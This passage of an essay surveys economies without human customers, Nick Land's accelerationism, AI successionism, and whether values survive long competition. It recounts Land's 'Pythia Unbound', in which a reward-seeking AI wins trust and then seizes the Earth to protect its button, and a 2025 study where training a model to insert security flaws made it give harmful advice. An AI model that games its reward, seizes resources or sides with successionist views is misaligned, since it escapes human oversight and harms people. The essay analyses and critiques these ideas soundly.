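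Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the machines instead, and compare this to harvesting from a growing tree. Taking too much stunts the tree, and taking too little leaves people poor while it grows. In their main model, the best tax rate depends only on how patient people are. If people value next year's consumption at 96% of this year's, the government should take 4% of the AI entity's capital each year. Under one set of more realistic assumptions, the best rate is about 11%. A weakness of the model is that the entity never resists the tax or moves its capital elsewhere. Moravec's plan for universal pensions had the same weakness, since it depended on taxing robot firms.

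### Does growth need people who want things?

*The Autofac Era*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, takes its name from Dick's story but expects people to stay in charge for a while. It gives 70% odds that AI will still lack motives of its own in five years. Such AI would do almost all mental and physical work, but it would have no preference between running and being switched off, so only people would have a reason to run it. Many firms would need only one to three people each to direct them, and total output would double every one to three years.

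According to the essay, the economy would still need a mass of consumers to avoid collapse. Governments would therefore invest in private companies and pay everyone an income from the returns. In the essay's forecast, this era lasts five to ten years and most probably ends when someone builds AI with its own goals. It could also end in a catastrophe, or the economy could stagnate once it used all the sun's energy.

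One commenter called the claim about consumers a classic mistake, arguing that if the rich kept their money, they would invest it or spend it on palaces and rockets, and firms would produce for that demand instead of making cars and houses for everyone else. The steel and robot loop supports this argument, since it grows with no consumers at all.

The writer also argued that an industry which serves only itself is a bubble and will burst. But a bubble bursts when buyers lose confidence that they can resell at a higher price. A robot that takes 2 tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore for 3 tonnes produces a surplus whether or not anyone has confidence in it.

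The essay gives a better reason to expect people to keep an income. Billions of people who had lost everything could attack the machines, so the owners would have to share. Another commenter replied that AI weapons would make such a crowd harmless, and that the powerful would then spend any surplus competing with one another instead of feeding people who produced little. The two agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. On either view, people's income would depend on whether they could threaten the owners, because the economy would no longer need them as workers or customers.

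The essay also assumes that only people can supply the motive for growth. But an AI doesn't need to want anything the way people do. If an owner tells a program to expand a firm and then dies or loses interest, the program may go on expanding it. The essay acknowledges this possibility and notes its close resemblance to Dick's factories.

### What agents buy from one another now

Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, distinguishes four roles that AI can play in economic decisions: calculating, advising, deciding on someone's behalf, and setting its own objectives. He judges that the economy is moving quickly from AI that advises to AI that decides. An economy with no human customers would need AI that sets its own objectives, or AI following instructions that nobody was left to change. Hadfield and Koh (2025) think agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision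 may spread across the economy in the coming decade, and ask what institutions such markets would need.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a small market with AI agents as both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent and $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled without consulting the employees, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

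In parallel trial runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model to buy and sell for them. The stronger model sold the same item for about $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, but the people with weaker agents didn't notice they were doing worse. Small losses like these could move wealth towards whoever has the best agents without anyone objecting.

One agent bought a bag of 19 ping-pong balls for $3 because an employee had told it to choose itself a present for under $5.

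Shopping agents have also become more common in ordinary trade. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted 197 times as many agent-placed orders across the fraud-prevention company's network of shops in the days around Black Friday 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly. The total number of agent orders may still be small if the starting figure was tiny, and these agents fill carts for human shoppers.

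Payments between programs look more like a loop. The most widely used system for them, x402, lets software pay for data or computing as part of a web request, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million of these payments on one network over 280 days. They totaled $44.1 million and averaged about 32 cents each.

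In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a provably closed circle. In another 64%, it moved between wallets that seemed to belong to a linked group. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, and they estimated that at most $20.3 million could be independent trade. Many of these circles have no outside customer, but unlike the steel and robot firms, they produce nothing. The number of payments is easy to inflate, because repeating all 136.7 million would cost only about $356,000 in network fees.

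Hodge (2026), of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, estimated in *Who's Actually Paying?* how much of this trade comes from AI agents and how much from simple scripts. He started with $52.7 million of payments made on three networks since May 2025. After he removed self-payments and other suspicious flows, $25.6 million remained, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents. He notes that his test may miss agents that repeatedly pay one service the same price. Even the higher estimate is only about $1.9 million, roughly what the world economy produces in half a second.

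In a 2018 talk, Korinek listed a falling labour share as another development consistent with the rise of artificial agents. By the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, workers' share of output in American business outside farming fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Much of that fall happened before AI agents existed, and the income workers lost went to human owners.

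The share of output that people consume is a better test, because it would fall towards zero in an economy that grew without human customers. American households still buy about two-thirds of what the country produces, about the same share as twenty years ago.

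## Why do some writers welcome the replacement of human values?

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander called an economy of machines trading with machines "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". Nick Land, the philosopher who inspired the post, doesn't think such an economy needs a purpose. Land taught at the University of Warwick until 1998, later moved to Shanghai and became a leading neoreactionary. Like Alexander, he expects competition to eliminate most of what people care about, but he welcomes whatever survives.

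### Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

Land gave his talk "Meltdown", which appears in his collection *Fanged Noumena*, at a Warwick conference in the spring of 1994. It borrows its language from cyberpunk novels and contains more prophecy than argument, but the mechanism it describes is fairly simple. Trade rewards whoever has better machines, and better machines speed up trade. Firms replace workers with equipment to save on wages, then spend the profits on better equipment, until "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". By then people are the slowest part of the system, and Land writes that "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." He calls the institutions that try to keep people in charge the "Human Security System", and he expects them to fail.

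Land treats capitalism and AI as a single process. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, cites a 1993 essay in which Land describes the history of capitalism as an invasion by an artificial intelligence from the future, which assembles itself out of human resources. This process doesn't require time travel, only that each stage of growth prepares the next, whatever anyone intended.

"Meltdown" lists the years in which the process passes a threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is exactly half the one before, from 256 years down to one. If the gaps kept halving, infinitely many thresholds would come before 2012, but that year passed without a meltdown. Land doesn't say what happened in most of these years, and the halving suggests that he got them from a formula rather than from history.

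Land's essay "Teleoplexy" (2014) restates the theory in terms of feedback. A thermostat uses feedback to correct a room's temperature, while a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker amplifies a small noise into a howl. Land thinks the economy is basically the second kind of system, with laws and customs acting as brakes. "Teleoplexy" is his word for the purpose that emerges from such a loop, as people make tools for their own ends and those ends then change to suit the tools. *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* describes the result as an artificial intelligence that forms inside the process.

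On this theory, resistance only causes delay. If investment in AI doubled every two years, a law that halved it once would only set the process back by two years. But a law that prevented the doubling everywhere and permanently would stop the process. Land's claim therefore depends on nobody being able to enforce such a law, and Bostrom and Alexander want a singleton because it could.

The idea that people should speed up such a process is older than Land. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of his philosophy, traces his view of capital partly to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. "Meltdown" quotes their suggestion that revolutionaries might go further with the market instead of withdrawing from it. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land argues that capitalism already overturns itself more thoroughly than any revolution could.

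In 2025, Nick Land advised people to cooperate with the acceleration. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he told The Spectator's Monica Sobchak in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. He also said that the acceleration "isn't progress", and that optimism and pessimism don't apply. But cooperating can achieve more than resisting only if the outcome is uncertain, and in that case resisting might change it too.

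### Gnon

In 2013 Land began writing about "Gnon", a name made by reversing the initials of "Nature or Nature's God". niplav (2019), in *Rationalist Gods*, quotes his definition: "Gnon is no less than reality, whatever else is believed." Believers and atheists can agree that reality has rules without settling who made them. Land thinks societies that ignore these rules decline, even if they do so for kind reasons.

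In a later post, "Hell-Baked", Land explains why he respects the rules, writing that "everything of value has been built in Hell". Natural selection produced brains and parental love through the deaths of vast numbers of creatures that lacked them, and he believes that anything no longer subject to selection will degenerate.

He is largely right about where these traits came from. But that justifies trusting selection only if it will keep producing things of value, which Bostrom questioned in 2004. One reader of Land's posts also pointed out that organisms can limit selection. A healthy body keeps its own cells from competing freely and is better off for it.

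Alexander agrees that people should obey Gnon as far as they must to avoid starvation and invasion. But he sees no reason to obey it further or take its side, because obedience only gains time.

### The disputed turn

In "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander says that Land went 99.9% of the way to a true theory of the future but "missed the very last turn", which was the orthogonality thesis. This is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If this is true, a superintelligence could devote itself to human welfare or to paper clips.

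Land's post "Against Orthogonality" starts from an argument his opponents accept, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim that a machine with almost any goal will have reasons to survive, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and be creative. Bostrom regards these drives as means to other ends, but Land thinks they are the only real ends. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), quotes his reason: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, everything people value for its own sake began as a means to something else. Because intelligence helps with any task, Land expects an advanced mind to pursue more intelligence above everything else.

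Pollack grants that Land may be right that love and loyalty exist only because they helped people pass on their genes. But many people now love adopted children, or use contraception, and care nothing about spreading their genes. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced an intelligent species that wants many other things, which is better evidence for orthogonality than against it. Land dismisses human goals as "monkey business". Pollack replies, "I'm with the monkeys", and adds that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose human goals.

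Another of Land's posts, "Pythia Unbound", discusses a question-answering AI whose only goal is to have its reward button pressed. It gives helpful answers until people trust it, then turns the Earth into machinery for pressing and protecting the button. Land thinks a machine that capable should forget the button and work on its own intelligence, but he doesn't explain why it would. The machine judges plans by how many presses they bring, so it would reject any plan to give up the button.

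Land's best argument is in "Will-to-Think". In an older thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. If Gandhi refuses, he is trusting something more than intelligence. Land considers this self-defeating, because Gandhi would have to use his intelligence to justify refusing.

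One critic replied that Gandhi has other options, such as finding a safer way to become more intelligent. Relying on intelligence also doesn't make it the highest goal, just as a traveller who needs a map to get home still wants to get home more than she wants the map.

Land is right that thinking can change people's values, but a change of mind isn't always an improvement. The New Yorker article *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes him answering questions from young employees of AI companies at a party in San Francisco. The musician Grimes told him she felt an urge to stop AI and "see beauty more". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful, but her change of mind would show only that AI is persuasive.

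In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani defends a polemical reply to Land by arguing that politeness is complicity when a position "immunizes itself against reasons".

### What each side has to show

Land makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that any sufficiently intelligent mind will give up its other goals. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and Land would need to explain what would make a mind do this. One of his defenders points out that curiosity seems to rise with intelligence from mosquitoes to rats, chimpanzees and people. But all these animals evolved by natural selection and share distant ancestors, so they are weak evidence about a machine that engineers train for a particular job.

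The other claim is that minds with other goals can exist but will lose to minds that put everything into growth. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what kinds of mind are possible. Alexander accepts this claim, which is also the argument about the Savers and the Patrons. To establish it, Land would have to show that competition will continue and that keeping another goal is always a disadvantage.

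Alexander needs the orthogonality thesis because his Gardener must become far more intelligent than people and still care about art and love. If Land is right about minds, the Gardener will stop caring about them as it gets smarter. If he is right only about competition, the Gardener can keep its values once it has no rivals. But the thesis shows only that such a Gardener is possible. Alexander still has to show that someone can give it the right goal before competition decides the outcome.

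### Is the fittest the best?

Even if Land is right about who will win, that doesn't make the winners good. Bostrom's example is a plague that kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but hardly anyone would think the world had improved.

"Meltdown" comes close to accepting the plague. It argues that only people insulated from an infection can judge it from outside, and that "viral efficiency is the terminal criterion". In his later posts Land puts intelligence first, which gives him a reason to object to the plague. But then he can't side with whatever wins, because mindless germs might beat intelligent machines.

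Bostrom also replies to people who welcome successors because of the great things they might achieve. He proposes that humanity keep the Milky Way, which would still leave the successors about a hundred billion other galaxies, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity should insist on this exception. But this doesn't help if, as Land thinks, nobody gets to choose.

### Growth that is supposed to serve people

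Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and borrows some of Land's language but usually not his conclusion. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* describes e/acc's members as mostly young AI engineers in San Francisco who want to build artificial general intelligence as soon as possible. The movement's best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted under the name Beff Jezos.

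The founders drew on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to form structures that absorb and dissipate more of it. They see life, markets and AI as steps in that direction, and conclude that civilisation should grow and use as much energy as it can. But a physical tendency towards something is not a reason to want it, just as the fact that a forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest is not a reason to start a fire.

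Members of the movement disagree about whether human values would survive. Its founding texts give no special status to biological life, which leaves room for machine successors. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) is much more reassuring. He lists Land among his "patron saints" and adopts the term "techno-capital", but insists that the techno-capital machine works for people. That promise depends on firms continuing to need human customers, and Land and Alexander both expect that need to disappear. Sobchak reported in 2025 that Andreessen was an official White House adviser.

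### Successors as heirs

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes a Vox article that defines AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir", even if people go extinct. Torres objects that the label leaves out those who want to replace humanity with transformed versions of themselves. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts an interview in which Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should survive, then said yes and explained that he wanted technology to transform people radically. But if transformed people kept competing, they would face the same pressure as machines to drop their values.

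Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, is closer to Vox's definition. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He counts both AI and enhanced humans as possible successors.

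Sutton's first and last reasons are the familiar argument from competition, but he thinks people can be proud of the result. Like Moravec, he suggests seeing the machines as humanity's offspring. He also thinks people can teach them general principles, such as integrity, but shouldn't expect to control their goals. So he accepts that particular human values may disappear, without claiming that all must.

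Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, sets a stricter condition. He wants a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025.

Faggella accepts that humanity may not last, and that its successors may have values people can't imagine. But by his standard, Bostrom's rich world with nobody conscious in it would be a failure. He therefore wants governments to coordinate and restrain the race to build advanced AI, because a race favors machines that compete well, whether or not they are conscious.

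## Do competitors have to give up their values to win?

Land and Faggella want different things from humanity's successors, but both expect competition to favour whoever puts winning first. An agent that loves art can also put winning first. It can compete just as hard as a rival that cares only about growth, then pursue art once the competition is over. If this strategy works, competition will remove much less of what humans value than Bostrom and Alexander feared.

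### What waiting costs

The Patrons lost ground to the Savers because they spent a tenth of each period's gain on art. If they instead reinvested everything and bought nothing until period fifty, both lineages would double every period and the Patrons would still own half of all wealth. They would then have 1,126 trillion times their original fortune to spend on art. Patrons who buy as they go would, by period fifty, have spent about 10 trillion times their original fortune and have 87 trillion times that fortune left.

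A lineage that waits must make sure its descendants will still want art when the wait ends, which may slow its growth a little. The table shows what share it keeps against an equally rich rival that makes no such effort.

| Cut in growth factor each period | Share after 50 periods | After 200 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 45% | 27% |
| 1% | 38% | 12% | 0.004% |
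| 5% (the original Patrons) | 7% | 0.004% | Practically nothing |

If checking that copies keep their values reduces the growth factor by 0.1%, the lineage still holds about 49% after fifty periods. But the reduction compounds, so whether waiting succeeds depends on how much growth a lineage must give up to preserve its values and how many periods the competition lasts.

### Four days behind the Locusts

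Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of AI, argued in a 2012 blog post that keeping its values could put a competitor at almost no disadvantage. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that fly to a star, build more probes there and launch those towards other stars.

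Such a probe needs a huge store of information about engineering and navigation. Shulman guessed that instructions to create happy lives later would add about a billionth to that store. Most of the probe's mass would be engines, fuel and shielding, so the extra data might slow it by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days at close to the speed of light.

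In an endless universe, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually matter, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. Shulman answers that the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. Probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light years, so the race has to end. His argument also requires that the probes' instructions survive billions of years of copying and that settlers can defend what they have taken. One reader added that the probes might be conscious and suffer on the way.

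### Selection for patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to competition in general. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. Until they start spending those resources, selection should favour neither.

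Christiano argued that selection favours patience. Patient investors eventually own most of the money, and people who care about the next century may have more children to influence it. He expected influence in a thousand years to go to those who care today about what happens then. On this view, the original Patrons lost because they wanted their art immediately, not because they wanted art at all.

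Christiano gave two reasons why history looks different. Animals rarely plan backwards from distant goals, so the ones that spread had direct urges to eat, breed and hold territory. People plan better, but they can't reliably pass on their values. Even a charitable foundation drifts towards the values of the people it can hire. Machines that planned far ahead and copied themselves exactly would have neither problem.

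But a patient agent isn't necessarily altruistic. One that wants to cover the galaxy in statues of itself can wait just as long as one that wants to fill it with happy people. Christiano links patience to altruism by observing that people's wishes about the distant future are mostly moral, though he admits he based this mainly on academics and intellectuals. *Why might the future be good?* contrasts a world that turns out well because people bargain for what they want for themselves with one that altruists deliberately make good. Christiano relies on the altruists, who he thinks would create most of the value even with 1% of the resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

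One reader objected that people's values might change before anyone built such far-sighted machines, and that machines with stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition from other designs. Christiano agreed that he hadn't dealt with the transition. He put the chance that people would manage it above 50% but below 90%.

### Stealing the winner's strategy

Christiano (2019) gave the idea its current name in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The term comes from game theory. Suppose the second player in tic-tac-toe had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark never hurts. The players can't both win, so no such method exists.

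In Christiano's version, people with good AI can copy whatever an AI with alien goals does to gain influence. If people control 99% of the world's resources when the competition starts, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. Their AI systems can gather money and power, which are useful for almost any purpose, and people can decide later what they ultimately want.

This works only if an AI that serves people is as capable as one that doesn't, and only if its owners let it save. Christiano accepted that an AI might start with an advantage because it cared more about the distant future than the average person does. He thought this would make people lose ground once, after which the people who did care about the distant future would keep pace. A critic replied that people could still lose much of the universe in that one setback. The critic also feared that an assistant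 that went along with its owner's mistakes would lose to a machine that made fewer.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Carlsmith points out that Alexander's essay treats two problems as one. The first is like an arms race, which an agreement that both sides trust can end. The second, harder problem arises when good values are themselves a handicap. A utilitarian and a paper-clip machine can behave identically until the end, when the utilitarian makes happy people and the machine makes paper clips. Carlsmith then looks for values that would force the utilitarian to behave differently before then.

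### Values that cannot wait

An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't wait until the contest is over to be honest, because the contest is when it would gain by lying. Caring for fragile human bodies is also a disadvantage, since a rival with nobody to protect can take more risks and has fewer weak points to defend.

Avoiding suffering is harder to classify. Suppose the fastest way to grow requires workers who suffer, and the number of workers doubles every period. All the work done before period fifty adds up to slightly less than the work done in period fifty alone. If a happy population of the same size lasted for a thousand periods afterwards, the earlier suffering would be a small part of the total. Someone who thinks later happiness can make up for that suffering might go ahead, but someone who thinks it wrong to make one person suffer for another's happiness would refuse and fall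 behind.

Consciousness raises a similar problem. A lineage could let unconscious machines compete on its behalf, with instructions to create conscious minds afterwards. That might satisfy a person who wants the distant future to contain conscious beings, but not one who wants to go on being conscious. The unconscious machines would also have to judge whether the minds they created were conscious.

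### When is it safe to stop?

As long as wealth doubles every period, waiting one more period always doubles the amount of art that wealth can buy. A lineage that wants as much art as possible therefore has no reason to stop saving at period fifty instead of fifty-one. If growth never ended, the lineage would never buy any art, and nobody could distinguish its behavior from that of the Savers.

Growth must end in a finite universe, but the rivals may remain afterward. Suppose the Patrons and the Savers each own half of everything. The Patrons turn nine-tenths of their half into art and the rest into weapons, while the Savers turn all of theirs into weapons. The Patrons are safe only if they can hold off an enemy with ten times their strength. If a defender can hold off only twice its own strength, the Patrons must keep half of what they own in weapons for as long as the Savers remain a threat.

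Lasting peace would therefore help the Patrons as much as patience does. Any of Assadi's three conditions (a world government, strong agreements or a lasting advantage for defenders) could make it safe for a patient lineage to start spending.

Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours the defender, and their confidence surprises him. One commenter on his talk put the chance that it does at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would therefore lose roughly 20% of the future's value on average, assuming that everything is lost if defence fails and almost nothing if it holds. The commenter also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical event that could destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger one, a strong defence at home would not protect anyone from it.

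### Would anyone still want the art?

Long competition could change what a lineage values, just as a woman who works eighty hours a week so that she can retire and paint may discover at sixty that she prefers business. Carlsmith suspects that agents who come to value power and growth for their own sake, and so never hesitate over when to stop, may have an advantage over those who value them only as means.

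This is one of two routes to what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result may be good or bad. The definition excludes deliberately created markets and elections, as well as compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied. On one route, technology stops changing, so whatever practices give an advantage at that point may dominate forever. On the other, competition changes what the competitors want. Even if they later gain the power to choose their future, they will choose according to their changed values, just as the patient Patrons would be free to buy all the art they liked by period fifty but would not want any.

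*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) argues that human values are not arbitrary, because they came from Malthusian competition. If Millidge is right, minds that compete under new conditions will tend to acquire values suited to those conditions, unless something preserves the old ones.

Assadi thinks advanced AI might be able to keep values from changing. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI need not age. It could also store far more detail about what its makers wanted than any book could, correct copying errors, and return to an earlier version of itself if its goals began to drift.

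Keeping an AI's record of its goals intact is relatively easy. Suppose an AI keeps three copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of damage in a given year, and repairs any damaged copy every year to match the majority. Two copies would have to fail in the same year to cause a mistake. The chance of that is about three in a trillion a year, or 0.3% over a billion years.

The harder part, as Bostrom recognised, is that minds change as they learn. If an AI's goals sat in a separate file, it could learn anything without changing them, but in today's neural networks the same connections store both skills and values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to slip security flaws into computer code, and it began giving harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. A lineage could test for such changes and undo them, but returning to an earlier version would also erase what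 the AI had learned since. A rival that didn't care whether its values changed could skip the testing and keep the knowledge.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that institutions run by advanced AI could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate interference would disrupt them. Their claim is strong for a world at peace, but weaker for a competition, where rivals have strong reasons to interfere.

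Carlsmith doubts that a civilisation can keep its values fixed without intense control over both internal conflicts and outside threats. He also questions whether anyone should want values to be completely fixed, because that would end moral learning, and a lineage that had frozen its values in 1700 might still accept slavery.

### Burning the prize

Patience also fails if the best way to win is to destroy what everyone is competing for. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race of this kind. He calls the probes "seeds" and the places they land, such as stars, "oases". Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. Each colony decides how long to grow, then how many seeds to launch, how fast and tough to make them, and how far to send them. Its expected number of surviving offspring is

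G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, C is the cost of one more seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. This leaves out a fixed cost for building the launcher, and the formula applies at the very front, where every oasis is still empty.

Suppose a colony can make 10,000 seeds and one in a thousand survives, leaving it ten offspring. It could give up some of those offspring for speed by launching seeds earlier or flying them faster, which would lose more of them on the way. A lineage that did this would reach the next oases first. Its rivals would have to do the same, and the front would stop speeding up only when one seed in 10,000 survived. Each colony at the front would then leave just one successor on average, however rich its oasis had been, because it would have given up all the others for speed.

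Hanson also found that if seeds face a constant risk in flight, colonies at the front would wait to launch seeds until their own growth began to slow. They would then move on, leaving behind whatever was slow to exploit. He compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and no aliens. If settlers had passed through long ago, they might have taken only what could support rapid growth.

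Hanson's model describes the front of the wave of settlement, but he notes that most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind it. He says the model's most serious omission is slower settlers with different preferences, who could follow the first wave and use what it left.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) returned to the regions behind the front and gave a more hopeful answer. Colonies that have fallen far behind can leave a few settlers to develop an oasis permanently, and selection works against this only weakly because it diverts so few resources from the race. Those few settlers would be enough to fill a region, and they could keep it because Hanson assumes that an invasion across interstellar space uses more resources than it gains. What they did there would depend on which preferences their ancestors had happened to retain. So even in this race,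 most of the universe could go to lineages that still wanted something besides speed. Hanson thought there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

A lineage that leaves settlers at every stop, even at the front, falls further behind the more stops it makes. Suppose it leaves them 0.1% of its resources each time and has to cross a billion light years. With hops of 20 million light years, it makes fifty stops and, by the earlier table, keeps pace almost perfectly. With hops of a million light years, it makes a thousand stops, and its share of the front falls from a half to 27%. With hops of ten light years, it would disappear from the front long before the end. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, draws the same contrast between the short hops in Hanson's model, which allow many generations of selection,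 and long-range settlement, which involves only a few.

Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as each star they used up won them several more. They would stop as the universe filled up, since burning the last stars would gain them nothing. The Locusts would keep burning stars, but by then only in their own territory.

Carlsmith is less sure that the Eudaimonians could keep up before that point. If a Locust burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, an agent that wants to use galaxies can't match it without burning the galaxies it is racing for. Two agents that both want to use galaxies could agree to slow down, but Locusts would have no interest in such a deal. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require someone to prevent Locusts from arising or growing powerful, and the control this would take frightens him.

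The commenter who expected defence to win also pointed out that a race to launch the first probes would disadvantage people who wanted to reflect first. Anyone who spent a century deciding which values to send would start a hundred light years behind a rival who launched at once. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light is also very hard to call back.

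## What became of the assumption that uploads would come before AI?

Patient lineages can keep their values only if they have some to begin with. In the futures Hanson and Bostrom described, digital minds start with human values because the first ones are copies of people. This depends on engineers learning to scan a brain before they learn to build an intelligent machine some other way.

Hanson stated the premise in 1994 as a "what if" that seemed to him "rather likely". Computers get faster whether or not anyone understands thought, so he expected hardware as powerful as a brain to arrive well before anyone could write a program to match one. In the meantime, scanned brains would run on that hardware. He gave the alternative only a few lines, writing that owning loyal AI systems of human ability could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and that there would be hardly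 any point in working.

### The evidence for uploads first

In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson supported the premise that uploads would come before AI with an informal survey of people who had worked in AI research for at least twenty years. He asked how far the field had moved toward human ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Emulation needs cheap parallel computers, detailed scans and a good model of each kind of brain cell, and he thought all of these might plausibly be ready within about a century.

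The calculation works only if the researchers could judge how far they had to go and progress stayed at the same pace. Others expected AI much sooner. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016, whose combined answers implied a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave a different reason to take uploads seriously, which was that emulation had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of the technology of the time might reach, while nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. The roadmap grew out of an Oxford workshop that Hanson attended, and it divides the job into scanning, translation and simulation. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it and image every slice at about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which is fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Software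 would then trace each neuron through the slices, find its synapses (the connections to other neurons) and estimate how they behave. Finally, a computer would run the model with a simulated body and surroundings.

The plan assumes that the brain has "scale separation", meaning that a model can ignore what happens below some level of detail. Computers have this property, so a program can imitate an old machine by keeping track of its bits without modelling its electric currents. Turbulent water lacks it because tiny eddies affect large ones. If brains are like turbulent water, emulation may be impossible in practice. Most people at the workshop expected the right level of detail to be one of those in the table, which gives the roadmap's estimates for running one human brain in real time.

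| What the model includes | Operations per second | Earliest year on a $1 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also the chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier dates assume that computing gets cheaper as fast as it had for supercomputers, and the later dates assume the rate for ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century if the middle level is detailed enough.

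Hardware has roughly kept to the slower schedule. For a project with $1 billion to spend, the later date in the first row is 19 years earlier, in 2023. The American supercomputer Frontier, which cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom found it harder to forecast the work specific to brains, such as scanning large volumes of tissue, because few people did it and there was little commercial demand for it. They also named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

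### How AI overtook emulation

Hanson had mainly compared two ways of making a mind. Engineers could understand thinking well enough to write the program themselves, or they could copy a working brain. Deep learning does not require them to do either. They build a large network with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network predicts text well. Further training then rewards useful answers, and the result is a program that nobody wrote or fully understands.

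Hanson was therefore right that people could obtain intelligent software without understanding it, but wrong that they would get it by copying brains. Human writing was much easier to learn from than human brains, partly because so much of it was already digital.

By late 2026 AI agents, none of which contained a scanned brain, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

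### How far emulation has got

Emulation remained a tiny field. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals. As the report defines it, an emulation has to produce the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to match the outputs.

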